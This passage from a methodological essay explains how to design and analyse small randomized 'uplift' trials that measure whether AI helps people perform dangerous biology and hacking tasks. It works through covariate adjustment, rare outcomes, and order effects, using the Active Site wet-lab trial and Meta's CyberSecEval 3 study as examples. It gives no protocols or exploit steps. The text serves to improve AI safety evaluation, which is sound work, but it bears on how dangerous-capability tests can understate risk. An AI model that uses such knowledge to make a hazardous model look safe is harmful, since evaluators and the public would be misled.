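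Another option is an exact test, which does not need a standard error. The analyst shuffles the AI and control labels thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data give an adjusted difference as large as the real one. *Flexible covariate-adjusted exact tests of randomized treatment effects* (2014) developed such tests for an HIV education trial with only 15 groups of people in each arm. Adjustment generally raised their power, except in extremely small samples where the analyst selected covariates liberally. The drawback is that these tests only assess whether AI had any effect on anyone, not how large the average uplift is.

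Freedman recommended publishing the raw averages before any regression. Lin agreed, because a raw difference clearly did not come from trying many regressions and keeping the best one. But the raw difference should not automatically take priority. In the made-up trial, the unadjusted method is unbiased over all possible assignments, but it does not correct for the two-point lead that the team can see its AI arm started with.

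For an uplift trial of 20 to 50 people with arms of equal size, the safest choice is to adjust for one strong covariate with the same slope in both arms, use HC3 standard errors, and report the raw difference as well. Fitting a separate slope for each arm would add little precision when the arms are equal, and in a trial of 20 each slope would be estimated from ten people.

### What adjustment did in 50 medical trials

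Theory cannot say how well covariates predict outcomes in practice. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, collected participant-level data from 50 published trials with 29,094 participants. These gave 574 comparisons between a treatment and a control group on some outcome, 445 of them with numerical outcomes. The researchers tried six methods of adjustment, each with three choices of covariates, for a total of 18 combinations. (One of the methods applied only to yes-or-no outcomes.)

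Across all methods, adjustment reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for numerical outcomes, and by less for yes-or-no outcomes. By the formula above, a 13.3% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. It has the same effect on precision as adding about 15% more participants, but shortens a confidence interval by only 7%. Adjustment raised the estimates about as often as it lowered them, so it did not systematically favour the treatments.

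Adjustment also changed which results were significant. The table shows the percentage of numerical comparisons that became significant, followed by the percentage that stopped being significant:

| Method | All covariates | Three most predictive | Standard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, shared slopes (ANCOVA) | 17%, 4% | 6%, 2% | 6%, 2% |
| Regression, separate slopes | 12%, 7% | 7%, 2% | 6%, 2% |
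| Machine learning (targeted minimum loss estimation) | 5%, 3% | 5%, 2% | 5%, 2% |

The standard set was the outcome's value before treatment, any characteristics used for stratification, and age, sex and weight, where available. Some of the lost results were probably false positives from a lucky assignment.

ANCOVA with every available covariate looks best, but part of its advantage may come from underestimated variances. Each trial happened only once, so Shao and colleagues had to estimate the variances, and such estimates can be too low when there are many covariates. Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt (2026), in *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials*, found this problem in simulations of another regression method with yes-or-no outcomes. With 200 people and 40 covariates, the estimated effects were about right on average, but their standard errors were too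 small. One of the 50 trials, which tested cognitive training for children, had 38 participants and 21 covariates. By Siegfried and colleagues' formula, those covariates would have to explain more than 60% of the variance in the outcome for adjustment to improve precision.

Shao and colleagues recommend ANCOVA with a small set of covariates chosen in advance. Fitting separate slopes sometimes reduced precision in small trials. The machine-learning methods did no better than simple regression, and for yes-or-no outcomes they sometimes failed to produce an estimate. The 50 trials are a convenience sample of studies with public data, and many of the comparisons come from the same trial, so the median is a rough guide to what to expect in another trial.

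### How far the medical results apply to skill tests

Test scores are often easier to predict than medical outcomes. Lin cites a review of eight social experiments in which covariates explained more than 30% of the variance only when they included an earlier measurement of the outcome and that outcome was an achievement test score or a medical bill. Explaining 30% requires a correlation of about 0.55 with the outcome and improves precision as much as recruiting 43% more participants. An uplift trial might reach 30% if its pre-test closely resembled its main task.

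Many uplift trials will fall short of it. In the trial of cash rewards for students, adjusting for school grades lowered the standard error of the effect on university grades only from 0.158 to 0.146, the same gain in precision as adding about 17% more participants. That trial had excluded the quarter of students with the best school grades, and narrowing the range of a covariate usually weakens its correlation with the outcome. An uplift trial that recruits only novices, or only people with PhDs, also narrows the range.

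Without pilot data, a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 is a reasonable assumption for planning. A team can also revise its assumption during the trial. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (2025) proposes a way to re-estimate the required sample size without revealing which participants are in which arm. When applied to an HIV trial, the method cut the required number of participants by up to a third compared with an unadjusted analysis, although it occasionally raised the number slightly.

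### Designing a pre-test for an uplift trial

Luck affects pre-test scores as well as results. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people, and the share of outcome variance that the test explains is proportional to its reliability. Suppose scores on a perfectly reliable quiz would have a correlation of 0.7 with the results. Adjusting for them would then improve precision as much as recruiting 96% more participants. For a short quiz with a reliability of 0.5, the gain would be equivalent to only 32% more participants. Doubling the number of questions would typically raise the reliability to 0.67 and the gain to 49%. Adjusting for an unreliable pre-test does not bias a randomized comparison, but it corrects only part of any imbalance between the arms. If the quiz is so easy or so hard that everyone gets a similar score, adjusting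 for it corrects almost none of the imbalance.

Taking a pre-test can also change how people behave. Participants who are asked about a laboratory method learn that it matters, and they may look it up before the trial or ask the AI about it during the trial. The comparison between arms remains fair because both take the same pre-test, but it now estimates the uplift for people who have had a hint. That uplift could be larger than it would be without the hint if the hint helps the AI arm write better prompts, or smaller if it gives control participants something they would otherwise have needed AI to find. In trials of dangerous skills, a detailed pre-test might itself teach something hazardous.

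Teams can limit these effects by testing background knowledge instead of the steps of the task, withholding the correct answers, and leaving several days between the pre-test and the trial. Using course grades or professional certificates instead of a pre-test avoids these effects, though they may predict results less well. A team could measure the effect of the pre-test by giving it to a random half of each arm, but a difference in uplift between the two halves is an interaction, which a small trial is unlikely to detect. Half the participants would also have no pre-test score to use as a covariate.

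AI may weaken the link between what participants already know and how well they perform. If a model supplies the knowledge that novices lack, pre-test scores could predict results well in the control arm and poorly in the AI arm. With arms of equal size and equally spread scores, the precision gained from adjustment depends on the average of the two arms' correlations. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 without AI and 0.2 with it. A team that had piloted its pre-test only on people working without AI would expect adjustment to be worth 56% more participants, but it would be worth only 19% more. AI could also strengthen the link, if people need expertise to ask good questions and spot wrong answers. The larger gains among OpenAI's experts are weak evidence for this.

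Researchers must choose their covariates, like their strata, before they see the results. The temptation to pick a favourable analysis is greater with covariates, because ten candidates can form 1,024 sets. An analysis plan should name the pre-test and specify how to score it and how to handle missing scores. Everyone should take the test before randomization, because people who know their arm may try harder or give up sooner.

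### Using predicted results as a covariate

A team with data from earlier trials can combine many characteristics into a single covariate. It trains a model on people who worked without AI, uses the model to predict how each new participant would do without AI, and adjusts for that prediction as if it were a pre-test score. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepts this approach for the main analysis of a drug trial. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* says the agency does not single out one method of adjustment as the right one.

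Adjusting for a single prediction suits a small trial because the analyst has to estimate only one slope. By Siegfried and colleagues' formula, adjusting for ten separate characteristics instead of one prediction based on them would add about 24% to the variance in a trial of 50 people. If the prediction is poor, the estimated slope will be close to zero and the adjustment will neither help nor hurt much.

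The prediction helps more when the earlier data is better. Siegfried and colleagues show that the variance remaining after adjustment is 1 − R²q², where R² is the share of variance that a perfect prediction model would explain and q is the correlation between the actual model's predictions and the perfect model's. If R² is 0.5 and q is 0.8, 68% of the variance remains. If q is only 0.4, 92% remains, and the adjustment is hardly worth the effort.

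A high q is hard to achieve in uplift trials because their control arms are small, each trial tends to use new tasks, and a model trained on people from 2024 may predict poorly for people who have since spent two years working with AI every day. Human forecasts may be more practical. METR used developers' own estimates of how long each task would take in its software trials.

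## Rare successes and unused baseline scores: the 2025 wet-lab trial

Covariate adjustment needs a score collected in time and an outcome that the score can predict. The largest uplift trial in a biology laboratory had neither for its main result. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results. Only nine participants achieved the main outcome. Reasoning ability was the best predictor of success on an easier task, but the team did not test it until the end.

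### What Active Site did and found

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main laboratory methods. Over eight weeks they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone and without instructions. The 76 people in the control arm could search the internet, but the team blocked chatbots. The 77 in the AI arm could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

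The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was success at all three. The table compares the success rates with the rates the team had assumed when it chose the size of the trial.

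| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Assumed, AI arm | Assumed, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | | |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 58% | 53% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 85.5% | 58.5% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 63% | 42% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | | |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 18.8% |

Four people in the AI arm and five in the control arm completed all three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. AI users did 13.6 points better at cell culture, just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). A later statistical model that pooled the tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the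 lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from the participants' transcripts that the LLMs often gave wrong advice, which is one explanation for the small effect.

The control-arm success rates assumed in planning were close for cell culture but far too high for the other two core tasks. Under those assumptions, 75 people per arm would have given the trial 90% power. With the control arm's actual success rate, power was about 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, points out that novices' baseline ability had been a major point of disagreement, so the low rate is useful for planning the next trial.

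When successes are rare, the standard error is small in percentage points but large relative to the success rate. For the main outcome it was 3.8 points, which is about half the standard error for cell culture but more than half of the control arm's 6.6% success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the control arm's.

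### How the trial used the three techniques

The team stratified its randomization by whether participants preferred morning or afternoon sessions. The arms worked in separate spaces, and the team wanted to ensure that each session had enough workstations. Session preference is probably only weakly related to laboratory skill, so stratifying by it would have added little precision.

Stratifying by experience, which worked for a mix of PhDs and students, would not have helped much here either. Everyone was a novice, and the median score on a survey of biology experience was 3 or 4 out of 30. That score did not predict success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.02 per standard deviation).

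The main test, a one-sided Fisher's exact test, did not adjust for covariates. It takes the total of nine successes as fixed and calculates how often a random split of the participants would put at least four of the successes in the AI arm, which is 76% of the time. The result would have been significant only if at least eight of the nine had been in the AI arm.

The team had originally registered a z-test, which relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when successes are this rare. It switched to Fisher's test for every task before it knew who was in which arm. That was sensible for the main outcome, but Fisher's test is also stricter. For cell culture, the z-test would have given P ≈ 0.04 (calculated from the published counts, not reported in the paper) instead of 0.059. Neither value is strong evidence, because cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes and the team did not correct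 for testing several.

The trial used a parallel design, and differences between people seem to have mattered. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so completing the core tasks meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If success at the two had been unrelated, about four people would have managed both, but nine did. Some of this clustering must come from people who left early and so failed at everything, but some of it probably reflects lasting differences in ability, which a good baseline score might have captured.

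### Why an adjusted odds ratio answers a different question

For a numerical outcome, adjusting for a pre-test changes the precision of the estimated uplift but not what it estimates. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual method of adjustment can change both. That method is logistic regression, which fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + τ × AI + b × score,

where p is a participant's probability of success and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. A probability of 80%, for example, is odds of 4 to 1. The model assumes that AI multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, the odds ratio, which is e raised to the power τ.

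The US Food and Drug Administration illustrates the problem with a hypothetical drug trial in FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023). Half the patients have a biological marker that makes recovery more likely:

| Patients | Success with drug | Success with placebo | Odds ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With marker | 80% | 33.3% | 8.0 | 47 points |
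| Without marker | 25% | 4% | 8.0 | 21 points |
| Everyone | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 | 34 points |

The drug multiplies the odds of success by eight in both groups, but by only 4.8 in the two groups combined, because odds do not average the way probabilities do. With the drug, the odds are 4 in one group and 0.33 in the other, with an average of about 2.2. But the average probability of success is 52.5%, which corresponds to odds of only 1.1. Chance imbalance does not contribute to the gap, since the groups are the same size in both arms. Differences in percentage points do average, so the combined difference of 34 points is the average of 47 and 21.

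Both odds ratios are correct. The adjusted one, 8.0, describes the drug's effect on the odds of a patient whose marker status is known, while the unadjusted one, 4.8, describes how the odds in the whole population would change if everyone took the drug. The unadjusted ratio also depends on who is in the population. Morris, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials*, give an example in which the odds ratio is 9 within each of two equal groups and 5.4 overall. Tripling the size of one group changes the overall ratio to 6, but the ratio within each group stays at 9.

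This also makes the standard error a poor guide to whether adjustment has helped. In the trial of a treatment for fluid around the lungs, adjusting for the initial amount of fluid raised the standard error of the log odds ratio for needing surgery from 0.84 to 0.87. The estimated effect grew proportionally more, from −1.14 to −1.46, which moved it from 1.36 to 1.67 standard errors below zero. As *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* explains, adjusting for a good predictor generally widens the confidence interval of an odds ratio but still increases power.

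### Averaging predicted probabilities

A government deciding whether a model is safe to release will usually care more about how many additional people could succeed than about one person's odds. A team can estimate that number and still adjust for covariates. For this reason, Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020) argue in *Making apples from oranges* that "adjusted" should not be a synonym for "conditional", the statistical term for an effect among people with the same covariates.

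The method that FDA sets out has four main parts:

1. Fit a logistic regression of success on AI access and the baseline scores.
2. Use it to predict every participant's probability of success with AI, including those in the control arm, and average the predictions.
3. Predict everyone's probability of success without AI, including those in the AI arm, and average again.
4. Subtract the second average from the first to get the uplift in percentage points.

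This example uses three imaginary participants, with numbers chosen to resemble the cell culture results. AI multiplies each person's odds of success by 1.9, and each additional standard deviation of reasoning ability multiplies them by 1.95.

| Reasoning score | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 39% | 55% | 16 points |
| Average | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
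| 1 standard deviation above average | 71% | 82% | 11 points |
| Mean of the three | 55% | 69% | 14 points |

The estimated uplift is 14 points. The odds ratio calculated from the two means is 1.8, slightly below the 1.9 that applies to each person. The difference between the two odds ratios is much smaller than in the FDA's example because reasoning ability predicts success less strongly than the marker does.

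Averaging also protects against a wrong model. Alene and colleagues explain that each arm's predictions, under the condition its participants actually had, must average to that arm's observed success rate. The method therefore starts from the observed rates and corrects them only for differences between the arms' baseline scores. In a large randomized trial, the estimate is about right even if the logistic equation is wrong.

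FDA accepts an unadjusted main analysis, so Active Site's choice would have been acceptable in a drug trial. If a team does adjust, FDA wants it to specify the covariates in advance, say which of the two effects it is estimating, and generally adjust for the characteristics used for stratification.

### What a reasoning test could have added

At the end of the trial, 127 participants took a version of Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. In the control arm, the odds of success at cell culture were 1.95 times as high for each additional standard deviation on this test (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.44). In the AI arm, they were 1.84 times as high.

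These figures allow a rough estimate of what the team could have gained by giving the test before randomization and adjusting for the scores. The calculation is this author's own and assumes that scores are normally distributed and that an earlier test would have predicted success equally well.

With an odds ratio of 1.95 and an average success rate of 55%, participants' predicted chances of success have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The outcome, which is either 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45), or 50 points. The correlation between prediction and outcome is therefore about 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. The same steps give about 0.27 in the AI arm. If we average the two correlations and apply the 1 − ρ² formula, we find that adjustment would have removed about 8% of the variance, as much as adding 13 people to the trial. The standard error of the uplift in cell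 culture would have fallen from 7.8 to about 7.5 points.

That gain is modest and uncertain. The odds ratio for both arms together was 1.91, with a confidence interval of 1.24 to 2.94. Adjustment would have been equivalent to adding 1% more participants at the lower end of that interval and about 23% more at the upper end. Still, a short test takes very little work compared with recruiting and supervising 13 more novices for eight weeks.

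### Why nine successes leave little to adjust

Adjustment would have helped even less with the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks. If reasoning ability predicted this outcome as strongly as it predicted success at cell culture, someone one standard deviation below average would have about a 3% chance of success, and someone one standard deviation above average about a 9% chance. Because even the higher scorer would usually fail, the scores would do little to identify the nine participants who succeeded. By the same calculation as before, adjustment would remove between 2% and 3% of the variance, equivalent to adding about four participants.

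For a covariate of moderate strength, the share of variance explained is roughly

b² × p(1 − p),

where b is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio per standard deviation and p is the success rate. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the participants succeed and only 0.055 when 6% do. Simulations of cancer trials in *More efficient and inclusive time-to-event trials with covariate adjustment* found a similar pattern for outcomes such as relapse. They suggest that when events are rare, covariates may be more useful for recruiting people who are likely to have one. An uplift trial could do the same by recruiting stronger novices, but its result would then apply only to people like them.

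Estimating the adjustment is also difficult. About 18% of the participants studied humanities or other subjects outside science and technology. Even if field of study made no difference, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none of the nine successes came from this group. Logistic regression would then push the group's estimated odds towards zero without settling on a value, a problem called separation. Modified versions of logistic regression prevent this, but Alene and colleagues warn that they can bias the averaged predictions or shrink the estimated effect towards zero.

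Morris and colleagues had related problems in a much larger trial, which evaluated an online service for sexually transmitted infection testing. Only 27 of the 1,739 people with known results received a diagnosis, three times the number of successes in Active Site's trial, and the planned covariates required 18 coefficients. A regression that directly estimated the difference in percentage points failed to produce an answer. *Estimating relative risks and risk differences in randomised controlled trials* warns of the same failure when events are rare. The methods that did work gave somewhat different estimates, ranging from about 2.4 to 2.6 times as many diagnoses with the service.

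Confidence intervals are also difficult to calculate. A common method, the bootstrap, repeats the analysis on many new datasets drawn at random from the original participants. With four successes in one arm and five in the other, about 2% of these datasets would have an arm with no successes, and logistic regression would give no finite estimate for them.

A safer method is to weight participants so that the two arms have matching baseline scores. It uses the covariates to predict which arm people are in, not whether they succeed, and the arms here were almost equal in size. Morris and colleagues consider it the method least likely to fail, though its standard errors can be slightly too small in small trials. It would have given Active Site an estimate, but adjusting for covariates that explain 3% of the variance adds little precision with any method.

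A more detailed outcome would have helped more. The team also recorded how far each person got through the steps of four of the tasks, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely repeat one another. But a single progress score for each person, named in advance as the main outcome, would have varied across all 153 participants instead of only separating nine from the rest, leaving more variation for a baseline score to predict.

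### Scores measured after the trial had started

The trial's so-called baseline scores came from several different times:

| Measure | When the team collected it |
|---|---|
| Preferred session | Before randomization |
| Baseline surveys | Session 5, according to the trial's diagram |
| AI use and YouTube searches | Throughout the trial |
| Nonverbal reasoning | End of the trial |

The surveys covered topics including biology experience and attitudes to AI. The missing answers fit the surveys' late date, since two people in the AI arm withdrew within 48 hours of the start and two in that arm have no demographic data. By session 5, everyone else had spent several days in the laboratory, with or without AI.

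The FDA repeats an international guideline's warning against adjusting for anything measured after randomization, because the treatment may have affected it. Adjustment corrects for the difference between the arms' average scores, which is due to chance if the scores come from before randomization but may partly be an effect of AI if they come from later. Suppose AI raised scores on a later test by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation went with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of success. Adjustment would then subtract three percentage points of real uplift. An AI user and a control participant with the same score on that test would not be equally able, because the AI user needed help to reach it.

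The risk varies between measures. Attitudes to AI are plainly unsuitable because they changed in opposite directions during the trial. Control participants became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while AI users became less convinced that it had. Self-reported biology experience is probably safer, although a few days of pipetting could change how people rate their pipetting experience. Eight weeks with a chatbot seems unlikely to alter nonverbal reasoning, and the arms' average scores were close, at 114.4 with AI and 115.5 without. But people whose experiments had gone well might have tried harder on the reasoning test, which would exaggerate how well it predicts success. Scores are also missing for 26 people, and if AI influenced who stayed to take the test, the remaining participants in the two arms may not be comparable.

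Active Site avoided most of this danger by using the scores only in exploratory analyses of whether AI helped some people more than others. It found no sign of such a difference, though a trial of this size could easily miss one. A similar problem affects the trial's analysis of the 128 people who met its attendance rules. Among them, AI users led at cell culture by a significant 17 points (P = 0.025), but attendance happened after randomization too. Anyone who finished all five tasks early also qualified, so inclusion in the analysis could depend on success.

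The team could have tested reasoning ability earlier, during the four-hour course on using AI that everyone took before randomization. Because it then randomized all 153 people in one batch, it could have used the scores for stratification, adjustment or both. For anyone who missed the test, it could have used the average score of everyone else, as *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* recommends. Dropping them would be worse, because losing 26 of 153 people reduces precision by more than adjusting for the test would have increased it.

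## Everyone works without AI first, then with it: Meta's 2024 hacking study

A baseline score only partly predicts how well someone will do a task without AI. Researchers can measure that performance directly by having every participant work both without AI and with it. This within-participant design can be far more precise than comparing separate groups. Meta used it in 2024 to test whether its language model Llama 3 405B made people better at hacking. But everyone in the study worked without AI first, so researchers can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of an hour of practice.

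### What Meta did and found

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 62 Meta employees. Thirty-one were experts with experience such as professional penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission). The other 31, whom the team called novices, had technical backgrounds but little or no such experience.

Each participant had an hour to break into a computer on Hack The Box, a website for practising hacking, using a search engine. Five to ten minutes later, they had another hour to break into a different computer, using both a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama 3 405B. The team divided each attack into four phases: scanning the target, spotting a possible weakness, exploiting it and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports using records of the commands they had typed.

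| Session with AI compared with session without | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase | 9 min 12 s less | 1 min 44 s less |
| P-value for phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The 22% increase is small in absolute terms. The novices completed 26% of the 124 possible phases without AI and 31% with it. None of them took full control of a computer in either session. The time savings are hard to interpret because they cover only people who reached the same phase in both sessions.

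Twenty-two novices and 17 experts thought they had learned faster with the model. But participants' opinions of the model were poor predictors of their improvement, with all correlations below 0.2.

Wan and colleagues conclude in their main text that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. In their appendix, they are more cautious and say that the data cannot show whether the differences came from the model, chance or bias. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the model, reports "insignificant uplift" for both groups and does not mention that the order of the sessions might matter.

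The findings have little bearing on current AI. Sperisen and colleagues gave AI agents the challenges from the 157-person hacking trial, and agents available by April 2026 solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Meta's study is still a useful example of how a fixed order affects an estimate.

### Why comparing people with themselves is precise

When everyone works under both conditions, an unusually able person raises both averages, so their ability cancels out when the team subtracts one average from the other.

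If scores have variance σ² in both sessions and the correlation between a person's two scores is ρ, one person's difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), just like a gain over a pre-test. Averaging the differences over N people divides this by N:

variance of the paired estimate = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N.

The variance in a parallel design is 4σ²/N, and the variance of the paired comparison is (1 − ρ)/2 times that. The division by 2 arises because each person supplies a score under both conditions, and it applies even if the two scores are unrelated. The factor 1 − ρ comes from removing lasting differences between people. *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs* (Lakens, 2016) gives the same result for sample size, with a paired design needing (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a parallel trial.

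For 62 people, the number in Meta's study, the formulas give:

| Design | Variance | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Parallel trial with equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 4σ²/N | 0.25σ | 0.71σ | 62 people |
| Paired, ρ = 0 | 2σ²/N | 0.18σ | 0.50σ | 124 people |
| Paired, ρ = 0.3 | 1.4σ²/N | 0.15σ | 0.42σ | 177 people |
| Paired, ρ = 0.6 | 0.8σ²/N | 0.11σ | 0.32σ | 310 people |

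At a correlation of 0.6, the paired comparison is as precise as an unadjusted parallel trial with five times as many participants. Adjusting the parallel trial for a pre-test with the same correlation would be equivalent to having only 1.6 times as many. Part of the paired design's gain comes from each person doing two tasks instead of one. Per hour of participants' time, it is 2.5 times as efficient as the parallel trial at a correlation of 0.6 and 1.4 times as efficient at 0.3. In trials of dangerous skills, though, the number of suitable people is often a tighter limit than their time.

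Meta probably did not get the full benefit of testing each person both without and with AI. Its P-values came from a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups reach some event, here the end of a phase. The standard version assumes the groups contain different people, so it ignores the pairing, just as some analyses of stratified trials ignore the strata. A test based on the difference between the number of phases each person completed with and without AI would have used the pairing, and might have given smaller P-values.

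### What the fixed order costs

If everyone works without AI first, the average difference between the sessions estimates a sum:

second session − first session = AI effect + practice − fatigue + difference in ease,

where the last term is how much easier the second challenge is than the first. Only the total is observable. The two examples below use a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of two points.

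| | AI effect | Practice | Difference in ease | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless AI | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Helpful AI, harder second challenge | +1.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

In the first example, a team would credit a useless model with half a point of uplift. Practice could plausibly have an effect this large. Scharfen, Jansen and Holling (2018) cite a meta-analysis of 75 samples in which people who retook a test of cognitive ability gained 0.24 standard deviations on average, or about half a point on this scale. People gained more when they retook the identical test than when they took an alternate version. Practice might matter more or less in hacking challenges, which differ from such tests.

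In the second example, the model adds a full point, but the team detects no effect. This is the worse mistake in a trial of dangerous skills, because it could make a hazardous model look safe.

Education researchers have long known about this problem. Campbell and Stanley (1966) classed studies that measure one group before and after a treatment as "pre-experimental" rather than true experiments. In *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education*, Bierer, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2025) explain that such a study can show that something changed, but not that the treatment caused the change. They wrote the paper because medical educators still often use this design.

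This design is much rarer in uplift research. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers, 15 were randomized trials with at least two arms. The definition of a randomized trial in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires researchers to randomize people's access to AI, so *CYBERSECEVAL 3* would not count as one.

### How far the problem affects Meta's results

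Meta did remove one term from the sum. It used two target computers and randomly assigned half of each group to attack one first and half to attack the other first. If one computer was easier, people who attacked it second would seem to improve and the rest would seem to get worse, and the two errors would roughly cancel out in the average. So a difference between the computers could not have produced the second example in the table in Meta's study.

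Practice could still have contributed to the gain in the second session. Both sessions used the same attacking computer, the same tools and the same four phases, so an hour on one target was good preparation for the next. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have reused techniques from the first session, and that after such a short break they did not need to warm up again. Practice would account for the novices' entire gain if it helped seven of the 31 get one phase further.

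Other influences worked in the opposite direction. Some early sessions overran, which may have put people with meetings to attend under more pressure during the AI session. The second hour of hacking was also likely to be more tiring than the first. These influences might have hidden a real benefit, including among experts, who completed slightly fewer phases with AI. Seven experts had to do the AI session on a later day because of a model outage, so practice, fatigue and cold start would have affected them differently from the other participants. We don't know which influence was strongest, so we cannot tell whether the study overstated or understated the uplift.

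One caveat Wan and colleagues list is that a participant let the model finish its long answers instead of interrupting, because the observers might want the complete text. This would have slowed the participant down whichever session came first. The choice of easy targets also limits the study regardless of session order, because results on them provide little evidence about uplift on harder ones.

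### Why more participants or separate groups would not help

More participants would make the estimate more precise without moving it any closer to the effect of AI. In the example of the useless model, if the correlation between each person's two scores is 0.6, the standard error with 62 people is 0.23 points. An apparent uplift of half a point would then be statistically significant about 60% of the time. With 200 people, it would be significant about 98% of the time. The confidence interval would narrow around 0.5 even though the true effect is zero.

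The precision of the paired comparison has the same drawback. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the trial of 62 people would wrongly show significant uplift about 38% of the time. A noisier study would produce this error less often, but only because it would be less likely to detect any difference, real or not.

Regression cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of working in the second session either, because the data columns marking AI use and the second session are identical in Meta's study. Adjusting for a pre-test does not help, since the imbalance is between sessions and each person appears in both.

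In a study like Meta's, sorting participants by expertise, as OpenAI did in its biology trial, still leaves the effect of AI mixed with other effects, such as practice, in each group. Novices have more to learn from an hour of hacking than experts do, so practice alone could produce a gain among novices and none among experts. Meta's result resembles this pattern, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that AI helps novices most. The larger gain that Aguirre and colleagues found among novices is also imprecise, but practice is a much less likely explanation for it because they compared people with AI to other people without it.

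A team that already has data from a fixed order can at least calculate how large a practice effect would be needed to explain the result, and judge whether an effect of that size is believable. For Meta's novices, a practice effect of about a quarter of a phase per person would be enough, which is easy to believe.

### What would have helped

Meta could have solved most of the problem by randomizing the order of the conditions as well as the order of the computers, so that half of each group had AI in the first hour. Practice would then have favoured AI for half the participants and working without AI for the other half. This crossover design has the same variance as the paired comparison above, 2σ²(1 − ρ)/N, so Meta would have needed no extra participants.

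A within-participant design is practical for hacking experiments. IARPA (2025), a US intelligence research agency, describes an experiment in which 34 people each attacked a simulated network in two one-hour sessions. One session included a trigger meant to exploit a bias in the attackers' thinking, and the other did not. The researchers assigned sessions to conditions pseudo-randomly and gave people a different mission each time to limit what they could carry over from the first session to the second.

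One advantage of a fixed order is that nobody can use what they learned from the AI in the session without it. A team could keep this advantage by having everyone work without AI in the first hour and then giving AI to a random half in the second. Both halves would have had the same practice, so the difference between them in the second hour would estimate the effect of AI on people with an hour's practice.

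This design is less precise than a crossover. It is a parallel trial in which the first session serves as a pre-test, so the variance of its effect estimate is about 4σ²(1 − ρ²)/N. With 62 people and a correlation of 0.6, the minimum detectable effect would be 0.57 standard deviations, compared with 0.32 for a crossover and 0.71 for a parallel trial with no pre-test.

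## Swapping the order for half the participants: a crossover trial of AI tutoring

A crossover design, in which a random half of the participants start with AI and the rest start without it, would have stopped practice from distorting Meta's estimate. The design's weakness is carryover, an effect of the first condition that persists into the second. People who start with AI might remember its advice, and people who start without it might learn more from struggling alone. If these lasting effects differ, they bias the estimate, however many people take part. Carryover is especially awkward when the outcome is learning, as in a crossover trial of AI tutoring at Harvard University, because a lesson is supposed to have a lasting effect.

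### What the Harvard trial did and found

Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes the trial, which the physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller led in autumn 2023 with 194 students on an introductory physics course. In the first week, one group had a lesson in class while the other had a parallel lesson at home with an AI tutor built on a GPT model. The groups swapped the following week. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the assignment was random and the lessons covered surface tension and fluid flow.

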